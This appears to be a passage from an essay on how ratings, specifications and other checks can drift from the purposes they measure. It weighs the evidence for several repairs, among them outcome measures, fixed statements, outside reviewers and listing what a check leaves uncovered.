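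Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) recommends adding longer-term measures, such as patients' recovery rates, where customers can judge only part of a service. A doctor who depends on patients' ratings may spend more time on bedside manner and less on difficult clinical decisions. The recommendation comes from a mathematical model, not a trial. If the doctor's pay also depended on recovery rates, the doctor might prefer to treat healthier patients.

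Outcomes also have to be visible and failures tolerable. Gruber and colleagues could draw on records of millions of hospital visits. A machine that makes DNA might do irreversible harm the first time its specification fails, so attacking the specification before the machine is used matters much more. In open mathematics there is no separate outcome to observe, only the judgment of people who understand the question.

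Fixing the statement before the search for a proof begins stops anyone from adjusting it to suit the proof, but there is less evidence that this produces better statements. The published version of the Jacobian conjecture was right, but that of Erdős's conjecture on Sidon sets contained an error. A fixed statement does give other people time to find such errors if they check it.

A little experimental evidence supports having other people write or review the statement. The programmers who worked from a reviewed specification of the speeding law disagreed less than the others, though they still disagreed. Reviewers can also share the writer's blind spots or faithfully translate a flawed source.

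The surrogation experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since managers who chose the strategy themselves were less likely to confuse it with its measures. The two findings are compatible if the people doing the work help decide the purpose and somebody else writes the check. For example, a hospital's doctors could help decide what timely care means, while an outside body sets and audits the time limit. This arrangement is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

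Of the repairs, stating what a check does not cover has the least evidence. The main support is the contrast between Amazon's and Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, and two projects can differ in many other ways. Listing the gaps does not close them, and it helps only users who read the list and then test the uncovered parts. But it takes little effort, and it makes it easier to see where the other repairs are needed.
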